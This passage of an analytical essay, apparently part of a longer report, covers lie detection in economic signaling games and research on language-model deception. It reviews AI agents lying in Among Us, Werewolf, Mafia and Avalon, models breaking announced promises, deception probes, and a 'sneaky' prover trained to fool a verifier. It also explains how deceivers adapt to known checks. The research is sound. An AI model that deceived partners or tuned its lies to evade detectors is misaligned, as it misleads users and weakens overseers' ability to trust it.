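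With this difference in interests, complete honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, at any hit rate from about 0.04 to 0.98 and at exactly 1, but not between 0.98 and 1. At a hit rate of 0.99, for example, an agent whose vans need 0.9 could claim 0.4 and count on being caught, because the owner would then spend the whole budget, which is what the agent wants. The agent's expected loss would be only 0.0036. Balbuzanov shows that no other policy towards caught liars makes complete honesty an equilibrium at hit rates between 0.98 and 1.

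Allowing vague claims does close it, making complete honesty possible at every hit rate above the lower limit. In the van sale, vagueness made the detector useless because the seller had committed to a rule that made its vague claims just credible enough. Here, the owner can treat any unexpected vague claim with suspicion and spend nothing.

The range of useful detectors shrinks as interests diverge. If the maintenance agent wants 0.2 more than the vans need, a detector is useful only if its hit rate is between 0.20 and 0.87. If the agent wants over 0.25 more than they need, only a perfect detector can make it completely honest.

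Even within the range, the model has equilibria other than the honest one, in which the sender reveals much less. The threat works because the owner assumes the worst about anyone it catches, for instance that an agent caught exaggerating has vans that need no repairs. As long as nobody lies, there is no evidence for or against this belief.

### What separates the two results

The degree of conflict matters because it determines how much a liar puts at risk. The seller of a faulty van loses nothing if the detector exposes its lie, because it wouldn't make the sale by telling the truth either. The maintenance agent gets most of what it wants by being honest and can lose that by lying.

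The outcome also depends on whether the sender can commit to a rule. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied a sender that always wants a higher action, as in the van sale, but cannot commit. According to Sadakane and Tam's *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (2022), they found that senders with middling or good news tell the truth, while those with bad news lie and claim to have very good news. A seller with a middling van stays honest because a buyer who caught the seller lying would assume the van was one of the worst. By contrast, Min and Ederer's committed sender can make a detector useless when there are three or more possible conditions. The comparison is imperfect because Dziuda and Salas also let the receiver choose from a range of actions and need extra assumptions about beliefs to reach a single outcome.

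Min and Ederer also examine senders whose rule binds only some of the time. In the van sale with a hit rate of 0.4, the rule has to bind at least 29 percent of the time for the seller to cancel out the detector's effect. If it binds less often, the seller cannot get the buyer to believe a claim that a van is sound. The seller's best option is then to call its sound vans faulty and hope that the detector exposes the lie.

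Better detection can hurt the buyer here. If the rule binds a third of the time, the buyer's gain rises to almost 11 as the hit rate approaches 0.36, because the detector picks out sound vans for it. Beyond 0.36, the detector makes unflagged claims of "sound" credible again. The seller returns to lying just often enough, its sales jump from 11 to 60, and the buyer's gain drops to zero. The buyer's gain below 0.36 depends on sellers that lie in order to be caught, which real sellers may never do. But the case shows that a detector can make a seller credible when it wasn't before.

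A penalty would give the seller of a faulty van something to lose. Min and Ederer leave penalties out, but the effect on a seller without commitment is easy to calculate. If a sale is worth 1 to the seller and a caught lie costs it *F*, lying about a faulty van earns it (1 − *q*) − *qF* on average. The seller does better to tell the truth when *F* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. At a hit rate of 0.4, the penalty must be worth more than one and a half sales, and at 0.2 it must be worth more than four. The penalty could be a fine, a lost deposit or the loss of future customers. False alarms would impose it on honest sellers as well.

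### Checks that cost money and detectors that make mistakes

So far, the detector has examined every claim without spending time or money, but an agent that checks claims against records spends one or the other on each check. In Sadakane and Tam's model, the receiver hears a claim and then decides whether to pay for an inspection that reveals for certain whether it is a lie. As before, the sender always wants the receiver to choose a higher action and cannot commit.

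In the equilibrium that is best for the buyer, sellers of the best vans make precise, true claims, and sellers of the worst vans copy them. The buyer inspects these claims at random. Sellers of middling vans give a vague but true description, which the buyer never inspects. They could also copy the precise claims, but a buyer who caught them would assume their vans were among the worst.

Some lying has to remain, because if nobody lied, the buyer would have no reason to pay for inspections, and without inspections every seller would exaggerate. On average, what the buyer learns from an inspection is worth exactly what the inspection costs, so the buyer gains only from the middling sellers that the threat of inspection keeps honest. Counting the lies a detector catches would therefore measure none of its value.

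In this model, an inspection that shows only whether a claim is false is better for the buyer than an equally priced one that reveals the van's true condition. A seller that exaggerates a middling van loses nothing if a full inspection exposes the lie, because the buyer then values the van correctly. If the inspection shows only that the claim is false, the buyer assumes the van is worse than middling. The advantage of the limited inspection depends on lying having no other penalty. If false claims were fined, a full inspection would also deter exaggeration.

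In *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025) model a sender of high or low quality facing a detector that can miss lies and raise false alarms. A more accurate detector makes the low-quality sender lie more when the hit rate is low, because of what they call a persuasive effect, and lie less when the hit rate is high. A developer that improved a poor detector and saw lying increase might therefore conclude that the improvement had failed, even though improving the detector further would have reduced lying.

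In their analysis, the best detector has as few false alarms as possible for its hit rate, but it doesn't have the highest hit rate available, because catching more lies also means flagging more true statements. A better underlying classifier can even lead the designer to flag a smaller share of the false messages.

False alarms can hurt a deceiver without helping its victim. Suppose the detector in the van sale has a hit rate of 0.4 and wrongly flags 10 percent of true claims. Three sound vans are then flagged and go unsold. That leaves only 27 unflagged true claims, so the seller can get only 27 lies through. It sells 54 vans instead of 60, and the buyer's gain is still zero. Min and Ederer prove that this happens with any detector below the threshold if its false alarm rate is low enough.

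A receiver can get more honest messages without being better informed. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study a sender that gains whenever the receiver guesses wrong. They call a detector aggressive if its hit rate and false alarm rate add up to more than 1, and conservative if less. When both kinds of correct guess are worth the same to the receiver, and the game has only one equilibrium, the sender tells the truth at least half the time under an aggressive detector and at most half the time under a conservative one. Yet in their numerical examples, the receiver does equally well with an aggressive detector and its conservative mirror image, because a receiver that knows most messages are false can read them in reverse.

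In those examples, a larger gap between the two rates helped the receiver. The best detectors also missed lies about as often as they wrongly flagged true statements. Pawlick and colleagues found, again numerically, that an accurate detector sometimes benefits the deceptive sender too. They applied the model to network defenders who disguise decoy computers as real ones, so the deceiver is not always the exploiter.

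### Students who did not lie more

At least one laboratory experiment has tested the prediction that senders will lie more when lies are easier to catch. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, a poster at the American Economic Association's 2024 meeting, Samad and Rentschler had 240 Utah State University students play a version of the van sale. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The sender chose how often to tell the truth about each colour, and the receiver saw this rule, the resulting message and any flag before guessing the colour of the ball drawn. The receiver earned 2 dollars for a correct guess, and the sender earned 2 dollars if the receiver guessed red.

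The fact-checker flagged false messages with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. Each setting had 60 students, who kept the same role for 20 paid rounds and met randomly chosen partners.

With one red ball in three, the formula for the van sale puts the threshold at a hit rate of 50 percent. Senders should call a blue ball red 50 percent of the time without fact-checking, 67 percent of the time when fact-checking catches a quarter of lies, and always when it catches half. Receivers should gain nothing from fact-checking at either of these hit rates. When it catches 75 percent of lies, they should gain even if senders respond perfectly, with correct guesses rising from 67 to 80 percent. The poster summarises the theory as predicting that fact-checking won't help, which is true only at the two lower hit rates.

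Senders did not lie noticeably more or less as fact-checking improved. But most receivers guessed a colour more often when the evidence made it more likely, so fact-checking helped them. Suppose, for example, that senders lied about half of the blue balls in every setting. With half of the lies flagged, an ideal receiver would guess correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with the 67 percent that theory predicts.

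Samad and Rentschler suggest that the students disliked lying, were less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or did not expect receivers to weigh the evidence properly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models the first explanation by giving senders a penalty that is smallest when they tell the truth and rises by more with each further step away from it. Another possible reason is that people misjudge what others will believe. *Why Don't People Lie More* found in experiments that senders often overestimate how much more believable the truth is than a lie, which makes lying seem less rewarding than it is.

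The experiment was small, with about 30 senders in each setting, and was reported in a poster rather than a full paper. It found no deterrence. The fact-checker helped by catching lies the students would have told anyway, much as the detector does in the exit game.

### Whether trained agents would behave like the students

Language models have often broken their word when their instructions rewarded it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), prompts told four models what they had publicly announced they would do in a game, then asked them to choose an action that would maximise their outcome. The share of decisions that went against the announcement ranged from 54 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in between. The paper calls this lying, but a broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it, and here the prompt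 had supplied the promise. These models are no longer the latest. Still, an aversion to lying that held the students back may not restrain an agent told to maximise its outcome.

The theory requires the seller to be willing to lie and to adjust how often it lies according to how good the detector is. A capable model that knew the hit rate and the buyer's payoffs could easily calculate how often to lie. Without that information, it would have to learn from experience. A model that does not learn between sales would keep lying at whatever rate its training and instructions had produced, and would resemble the students in that respect.

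Training could change this. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses agents that learn cheap talk through Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. If their learning settles, they end up close to an equilibrium, but they cannot sustain one in which the sender has to mix equally rewarding messages in exact proportions. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It treats the sender's and receiver's prompts as their strategies and optimises each in response to the other, so a developer could push a model towards the theoretical strategy without retraining it.

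A trained seller would probably still lie a little less than that strategy requires. In the van sale, a seller who tells even one lie more than the best number loses every sale, so a seller unsure of the hit rate would want a safety margin. With a hit rate of 0.4, if the seller lied about 45 faulty vans instead of 50, 27 lies would get past the detector and the buyer would be left with a gain of 3.

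Language models can also respond by changing how they deceive. In the death-room game, they switched from silence to outright denial once the other agents knew that someone had inside information, a change that a single lying rate doesn't capture.

The most direct evidence would come from running Samad and Rentschler's game with AI agents as senders, both before and after training them to win it. The premise is most likely to hold for agents trained to be honest and least likely for agents rewarded only for making the sale. With a hit rate of 0.4, the buyer ends up 12 better off per 100 vans if the seller ignores the detector, and no better off if the seller has fully adapted to it. A developer that tests a detector only on sellers that have never encountered it will measure the gain of 12.

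## Whether detecting and deceiving are one skill

A hit rate depends on the liar as well as the detector. The same buyer's agent might catch 70 percent of a clumsy seller's lies and 40 percent of a skilled one's. If the work that improves the buyer's agent also makes the seller better at lying, some of the gain in detection disappears.

Premise 3 allows for some loss. In the exit game with 20 percent deceivers, a cooperator whose detector has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2 gains 0.12 per partner. Suppose new research would raise the hit rate against the old lies to 0.8, and the gain to 0.16. If deceivers learn enough from the same research to bring the hit rate down to 0.75, the gain is 0.14 and half of the improvement remains. If they bring it down to 0.7, the cooperator is no better off than before the research, and below 0.7 the cooperator is worse off. The effect on cooperators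 therefore depends on how much of an improvement in detection carries over to deception, and by what route.

### Three routes from detection to deception

One possible link between lying and detecting lies is a shared ability. An agent planning a lie has to work out what its target believes and what would change the target's mind, while the target has to work out what the speaker wants it to believe in order to see through the lie. Scientific American summarises theories in psychology and neuroscience that trace both lying and lie detection to theory of mind and to general mental processes such as planning, attention and reasoning. If these theories are right, an agent that improves at one should improve at the other.

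Publishing what gives liars away can also help them deceive, because they can read it too. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* studied a game in which speakers chose when to lie. The results suggest that liars' behaviour depends partly on what listeners expect from a liar's speech and gestures. Publication does less harm when a sign is hard to hide. A van seller who learns that buyers distrust hesitation can answer faster, but one who learns that buyers compare the odometer with the service records has to forge the records.

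Developers can use a lie detector's output to train the model it tests, which can teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

### Good liars and good lie detectors among people

*You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012) measured both skills in the same people, using an interactive game in which participants lied to and judged one another. Those whose lies were harder to spot tended to be better at spotting the lies of others. The Psychologist gives the correlation as −0.35. It is negative because lying was scored by how easily others could tell a person's lies from truths, so better liars had lower scores. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in one skill account for about 12 percent of the variation in the other, so many good detectors could still be bad liars.

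Neither skill was related to intelligence or emotional intelligence, so the correlation between them is not explained by clever people being better at both. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) therefore describes a "deception-general" ability, but this term does not explain why the two skills are correlated.

*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* replicated the link between the two skills using the same game. Two earlier studies had found the skills to be unrelated, although in one of them the correlation was close to statistical significance. The replication attributes the conflict to the earlier studies not letting participants interact, since whatever links the two skills may work best when people do.

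It also found a possible mechanism. People took longer to respond when they lied, and those who slowed down more were easier to catch. Good liars seem able to control the delay. If knowing that pauses look suspicious makes people better at both noticing and avoiding them, the shared ability may be partly knowledge of a particular sign. The human result would then be a weak guide to AI agents, because a pause would not mean the same thing in a language model, whose response time depends on its hardware and how much text it generates.

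### Two ratings for each model

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) measured both skills in 18 language models, using a text version of the video game of that name. Each game puts five crewmates and two impostors on a spaceship. Crewmates carry out tasks, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when they can. If someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step time limit. The models received the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

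A model earns a deception rating from its games as an impostor and a detection rating from its games as a crewmate. Both use the Elo system, familiar from chess. Every model starts at 1500. An impostor's expected chance of winning depends on its own rating, *R*ᵢ, and the average rating of the crewmates it faces, *R*c:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*c − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

After the game, its rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 that faces crewmates averaging 1500 is expected to win 64 percent of the time (*E* = 0.64). Its rating rises by about 12 points if it wins and drops by about 20 if it loses.

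Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with models that were popular in April 2025. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others but were no better at detection than smaller or older models. Developers had trained the reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Deception ratings also rose with release date, but detection ratings did not.

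A separate set of 400 games between two models gave a similar result. Llama 3.3, the larger model, did better as an impostor, and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in frontier models favours deception over detection. If so, the two abilities can't be a single skill, because one improved while the other did not.

### What else decides a game of Among Us

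The ratings measure winning, and players can win without deceiving or detecting anyone. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, and an impostor can do well by choosing good moments to kill, which takes planning more than persuasion. In the data that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used to test automated detectors, 77 percent of actions involved no speech. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming could plausibly make a model a better planner and so raise its deception rating without making it a better liar.

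A later study of the same game, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), supports this doubt. It ran 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, with different numbers of crewmates and impostors. Crewmates won more often when they ejected more players and less often when they faced more impostors, but how much the players talked made almost no difference.

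Milkowski and Weninger also had Gemini classify deceptive remarks. It labelled 91.2 percent of them equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." It classed only 2.2 percent as outright false. On a sample of 50 remarks, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86 percent of the time, more often than the coders' labels matched each other. No type of deception predicted who won.

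Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But every ejection follows a meeting, so games with more ejections also contain more talk of every kind. These results come from one old model, and a better liar might well have won more games by talking. Still, the study shows that results in this game can depend almost entirely on things other than skill at lying.

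Teammates distort the ratings as well. Both impostors win or lose together, and so do all five crewmates, so a weak player gains points when its partners play well enough to win. Random teams should even this out over many games, but they do not correct for team size. One impostor makes up half of its team, while one crewmate makes up a fifth. Suppose that replacing an average impostor with a strong one raises its team's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, while an equally strong crewmate raises the crew's chance only to 54 percent. The impostor's rating would settle about 70 points above average, and the crewmate's only about 28.

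Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plot each model's deception rating against its detection rating and draw a line with a slope of 1 through the average. They conclude that most reasoning models are relatively better at deception because these models fall above the line. But if team size compresses the detection ratings, a model that is equally far ahead in both skills will also fall above the line. The plotted deception ratings do cover about twice the range of the detection ratings.

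Compression alone should shrink an upward trend in detection without removing it, and the paper found no trend. But a small trend would be hard to see in ratings this noisy. The reasoning models also differed from the others in age and size, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

### Scoring statements and transcripts

Agarwal and colleagues scored the players' judgements of each Werewolf statement against the speaker's own label, rather than using team results. The published counts give a hit rate of 57 percent and a false alarm rate of 44 percent.

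Being more or less suspicious would not have helped these Werewolf players much. Their suspicion scores had AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.55 and 0.58. This standard measure is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The paper starts from the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection as models develop, but it cannot test this because it breaks down its results by role, not by model. It also states that players caught fabrications more reliably than omissions, but its figures show the reverse. Players flagged 57.5 percent of statements that speakers labelled as omissions, 51.4 percent of honest statements and 40.1 percent of fabrications, so they flagged fabrications even less often than honest statements.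 These results are tentative because there were only 28 fabrications and the speakers labelled their own statements.

Keeping the detector fixed gives a fairer comparison between liars. *Hidden in Plain Text* had GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games and name the two mafia members. GPT-4 Turbo got at least one right in 52 percent of transcripts from games between GPT-4o agents and 59 percent of transcripts from games between people. Guessing would have given 38 and 40 percent, respectively.

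The evidence that GPT-4o deceives better than people is weak. There were 35 games between models and 28 between people, and the detector was run on most games several times, once after each day of play. By the fourth day, it was more successful on the GPT-4o games (78 percent) than on the human games (62.5 percent), though only 17 games lasted that long. GPT-4o's messages also averaged 110 words and people's messages 6, so the detector was run on two very different kinds of conversation.

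The design is more useful than the result. If researchers tested many models as liars against one fixed detector, and as detectors on one fixed set of lies, each model would get separate scores for lying and detecting that did not depend on teammates or tasks.

### Training a model to detect deception

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second half of that design. It presents 250 games of Avalon, in which three Good players try to complete quests and two Evil players secretly try to make them fail. One Good player is the Investigator and has to name both Evil players. Language models wrote all the dialogue. Each remark by the other four players is labelled with one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, telling half-truths or hard lying. After each round, the Investigator states how suspicious it is of each player and what it thinks the main suspects want others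 to believe.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games, then tested it and several frontier models on the other 25.

| Detector | Games in which it named exactly the two Evil players (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
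| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B after training (best version) | 18 |

Differences of two or three games could easily be chance, but the overall pattern casts doubt on the idea that detection stays flat as models improve generally. Three of the four frontier models beat the untrained small model under either prompt. In the Werewolf experiments on accusations, larger models were also better at identifying roles. The flat detection ratings in Among Us may therefore reflect the models of early 2025 or how the ratings work. Neither newer study measured how well the same models deceive, so they don't show whether deception is still ahead of detection.

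The small model's progress also shows that specialised training can improve detection without a larger model. A full training run took at most 35 hours on a single graphics processor. Some of what the model learned was specific to these artificial games. On 20 games that people had played, the best version named exactly the right players in 35 percent of them, up from 20 percent before training, but a version trained without tactic labels stayed at 40 percent on average. However, all the trained versions improved at judging suspects round by round.

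Saad and colleagues consider whether their data could help deceivers. They argue that the list of tactics comes from published theory and so adds no new ability to deceive. They point out that all the recorded reasoning is the Investigator's and none of it involves planning a deception. They concede that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive remarks.

The point about the Investigator's reasoning is weaker than it looks. In one example from the data, the Investigator infers that an Evil player expects ambiguity to delay an accusation, which means it has worked out the Evil player's plan. Saad and colleagues themselves argue that a deceiver has to model its target's beliefs, and that a good detector has to model how the deceiver does this. A model that learns to reconstruct such plans may also learn to make them.

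Training a detector on examples requires a supply of convincing lies, which is a further risk because someone could also use them to train a liar. Two of the four labelled speakers in each round are Evil, so the collection contains about 2,000 remarks by players trying to mislead. Developers might be able to make the data less useful for training a liar, without weakening detection much, by withholding the tactic labels. The best version of the detector used these labels, but one trained without them still solved 16 of the 25 games on average.

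These risks are all theoretical, because Saad and colleagues tested their model only as a detector. Having it play as an Evil player before and after training would show whether training had also made it a better deceiver.

### Detectors that cannot lie

A system can detect deception without being able to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe only outputs a score for how deceptive the model's current state looks, so it cannot hold a conversation or tell a lie.

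The researchers trained probes on Phi-4's activations, using material unrelated to Among Us. One set of examples paired questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. A probe trained on a different set of contrasting examples had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.996 for deception on the Among Us games.

These figures overstate how well the probes recognise deception. The deception label matched the impostor role almost exactly, and each model's instructions included its role. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a model was "thinking" as an impostor, even when it wasn't deceiving anyone. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 when it was given only the actions, without the reasoning behind them, but most of those actions were moves such as walking into another room, which may contain no sign of deception. On spoken statements alone, the AUROC was 0.98.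 The Werewolf players, who could see only what others said, did not reach 0.6, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the games and labels differ.

The probes also reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". Those trained on dishonesty could not detect ordinary factual errors, which is the right behaviour for a lie detector. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say the probes missed these errors because the model is not trying to be dishonest when it processes a wrong answer.

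Another experiment suggests that being able to detect deception inside a model does not automatically mean being able to control it. The researchers identified internal features associated with honesty and dishonesty, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.967. They then tried to make impostors more honest by adjusting these features. Small adjustments did not change the impostors' behaviour, and large ones made them produce nonsense. Although the adjustments failed to reduce deception, someone might still be able to use such features to increase it.

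In trade, a buyer's agent normally can't run a probe on the seller's agent because it has no access to the seller's activations. It would need the seller's operator or an independent auditor to run the probe and vouch for the result.

### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent that sees only its partner's behaviour can also detect some deception without working out what the partner is thinking. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a mathematical model called ℵ-IPOMDP, in which agents differ in how deeply they reason about each other. A shallow agent predicts others from their simple habits. A deeper agent also predicts what the shallow agent will infer from the deeper agent's actions, and can use this to mislead it. The shallow agent cannot work out what the deceiver is doing,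 because none of the opponents it considers possible reasons as deeply as the deceiver.

Their main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks the sender is either making random offers or trying to keep as much as it can. The receiver should refuse low offers from a greedy sender until they improve, but accept any offer from a random one, because refusing won't make later offers better.

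A deeper sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender is unlikely to make, and then offers much less. The receiver remains convinced that the offers are random and keeps accepting. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

Alon and colleagues then give the receiver two checks. The first tests whether the pattern of offers is typical of the sender it believes it is facing. For example, a run of identical offers is too regular to be random. A file-compression program can measure this regularity because regular sequences compress more. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with what it should have earned. If no known type of sender passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it is facing something it doesn't understand and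 refuses all further offers, which costs both sides money.

A simplified version of the earnings check shows that a receiver can limit its losses without knowing how a deceiver's trick works. Random offers between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 average 0.5, so a receiver that accepts all 12 expects to earn 6. A deceiver that offered 0.5 once and then 0.1 eleven times would give only 1.6. Truly random offers total less than about 4.2 only one time in 20. If the receiver treats any total below 4.2 as suspicious, a deceiver must offer at least 4.2 in total to pass as random.

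The deceiver in the model knows exactly how the checks work, so the model is also a test of what happens when knowledge about detection is public. The deceiver adapts by varying its offers and keeping the receiver's total within the expected range. It can work out how generous it must be to pass the checks, but it still has to be that generous. Deception continues but is less profitable, and the income gap between the two agents narrows. When the checks are strict, one type of sender prefers not to deal with the receiver.

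Strict checks have the same drawback here as in the exit game. They sometimes flag a sender whose offers really are random, and the receiver then loses money by refusing those offers. In the simplified version, a receiver using a threshold of 4.2 wrongly accuses 5 percent of random senders, and would wrongly accuse more by checking after every round.

The method also depends on knowing how honest partners behave. Alon and colleagues give the receiver an exact description of every type of sender except the deceiver. A buyer of used vans knows only roughly how often honestly described vans break down, and it may have to buy quite a few from a seller before that seller's record looks abnormal. Even so, better records and statistics can improve this kind of detection, and neither does much to help an agent invent a more convincing lie.

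### Training a detector against a liar

Prover-verifier games take the opposite approach and improve a detector by creating an opponent for it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested this on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it. The verifier became harder to fool during training.

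As training changed the solutions, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. The same training therefore produced both a better detector and a better deceiver.

However, the two abilities were in different models, so a developer can deploy the verifier and the helpful prover and withhold the sneaky prover. This separation depends on the developer's security and good faith, because anyone who can repeat the training can produce the sneaky prover too. Mathematics is also a favourable case, since the developer knows the right answers and can correct the verifier when it is fooled. In a negotiation, nobody may find out which statements were lies.

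### A gap in skill and a transfer of skill

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that the reasoning models of early 2025 deceived well but detected deception badly. We can infer little from this gap about what would happen if a developer trained such a model to detect deception. Its detection might improve while its deception stayed the same, or both might improve together, and the gap is consistent with either outcome. Reinforcement learning on other tasks may have improved deception without improving detection, but premise 3 depends on the reverse, which is detection improving without deception.

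The human correlation has a similar weakness. People who are good at both detecting lies and lying may have learned these skills through years of practice with other people, and teaching them to spot lies might still not make them better liars. A low correlation would not rule out transfer either, because detection training might improve everyone's lying by the same amount and leave the differences between people unchanged.

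A large gap could still matter in practice. If listeners do little better than guess, as in *WOLF*, liars have almost nothing to gain from becoming more convincing, while listeners have a lot of room to improve. Early improvements in detection might then be worthwhile even if much of the same skill also helps with lying. The advantage would shrink as detectors improved, because liars would again benefit from becoming more convincing.

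To measure transfer from detecting to deceiving, researchers would have to train one copy of a model to detect deception and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare how well the two deceive a fixed set of detectors. The second copy serves as a control, because further training of any kind could make a model more fluent or better at planning. Much of what the experiment needs already exists, since AVCORP's data and trained detectors are public.

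Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for premise 3 is strongest for detection that doesn't require skill at reading others. An agent can check records, compare results with expectations or, where it has access, use a probe, and none of these in itself makes it a better liar. The case is much weaker for training that teaches agents to infer what others want them to believe. The modest correlation in people suggests that the two skills are partly separate even there, but a developer who assumes the same of AI agents is guessing.

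## Whether detection keeps cooperation stable in a population

The share of deceivers is fixed in the exit game, but it would change in a real market because people copy, buy and retrain agents according to how well they do. A detector would then affect both what a cooperator earns from its current partners and how many of its future partners are exploiters.

### Why checking does not get rid of cheats

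In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) asks whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. He starts from blushing, which reveals a lie and embarrasses the liar. But people known to blush make attractive partners in any deal that depends on trust, so honesty can benefit them as long as others can recognise it. However, mimics, who look honest but cheat, want the same deals.

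If cooperators could tell mimics from other cooperators without effort, they would deal only with one another and mimics would die out. If they couldn't tell them apart at all, mimics would earn more than cooperators and take over. Frank's argument concerns the case in between, where telling them apart takes effort. Suppose that a cooperator in the exit game can give up 0.2 units of payoff to find out for certain whether a partner is honest.

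1. When there are no exploiters, a cooperator that trusts everyone earns 3 and one that checks earns 2.8. Cooperators stop checking.
2. When nobody checks, exploiters earn 5 from each cooperator, while cooperators earn only 3 from each other. Exploiters spread.
3. Each exploiter that a check exposes saves the cooperator 2. Once more than 10 percent of partners are exploiters, checking is worth its cost.
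4. If every cooperator checks, exploiters get only the 2 that comes from a partner walking away. Cooperators now earn 0.8 more than exploiters do, so exploiters become rarer until checking no longer pays.

The population settles at 10 percent exploiters, with about 70 percent of cooperators checking. Each type earns 2.7 on average, so none has an advantage.

Cooperators do better when checking costs less. At a cost of 0.1, exploiters make up 5 percent of the population and everyone earns 2.85. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' summary of Frank's model, states that in general a society has more defectors when it costs more to judge character.

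But "everyone" includes the remaining exploiters, whose payoff rises by 0.15, as much as the cooperators' does. *C* therefore equals *E*, and the payoffs show no asymmetric benefit from checking. Cooperators benefit through the number of exploiters, which has halved. In a population that has had time to adjust, comparing payoffs is therefore a poor test of premise 2, and the shares of each type are more informative.

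The example also assumes a perfect check. With the earlier imaginary detector (a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.2), an exploiter would average 2.9 from a cooperator that acted on every flag, while an honest partner would average no more than 2.8. Exploiters would spread even if every cooperator could use the detector without losing any payoff. Raising the hit rate to 0.8 would reduce the exploiter's average to 2.6, below the honest partner's. Unaided people, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Werewolf players all fall short of this standard. A detector can therefore benefit the agent using it and still be too inaccurate to stop exploiters from spreading.

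Exploiters can also improve their disguise. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes Frank's later argument that investment in scrutiny rises with the harm cheats do, and adds a parallel argument that investment in manipulation rises with what a successful cheat gains. In the example with 10 percent exploiters, a perfect disguise would be worth about 1.9 per partner to an exploiter, because most of its partners check and it would gain 3 more from each one it fooled. A perfect check is worth only 0.2 per partner to a cooperator, because few of its partners are exploiters. Each exploiter therefore has far more reason to invest than each cooperator, although there are nine cooperators for every exploiter to share the investment in a better check.

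### When deceivers can buy sophistication

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models deception and detection as evolving together. Each agent has preferences and a level of sophistication, which helps it deceive others and avoid being deceived. Its preferences may differ from its actual payoffs, so an agent can prefer to cooperate with cooperators even when cheating would earn it more. The lowest level of sophistication does not reduce an agent's payoff, but each higher level reduces it more.

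Agents meet at random and play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this time they cannot walk away. The more sophisticated agent has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Without deception, the two agents see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game those preferences create. Types that earn more become more common. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences and sophistication, can earn more than the agents already there.

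Heller and Mohlin prove that in games without ties between payoffs, a stable population always plays the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is mutual cooperation. A population of defectors cannot be stable, because newcomers could recognise and cooperate with one another while defecting against everyone else. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. Recognition favours cooperators here because defectors gain nothing by finding one another.

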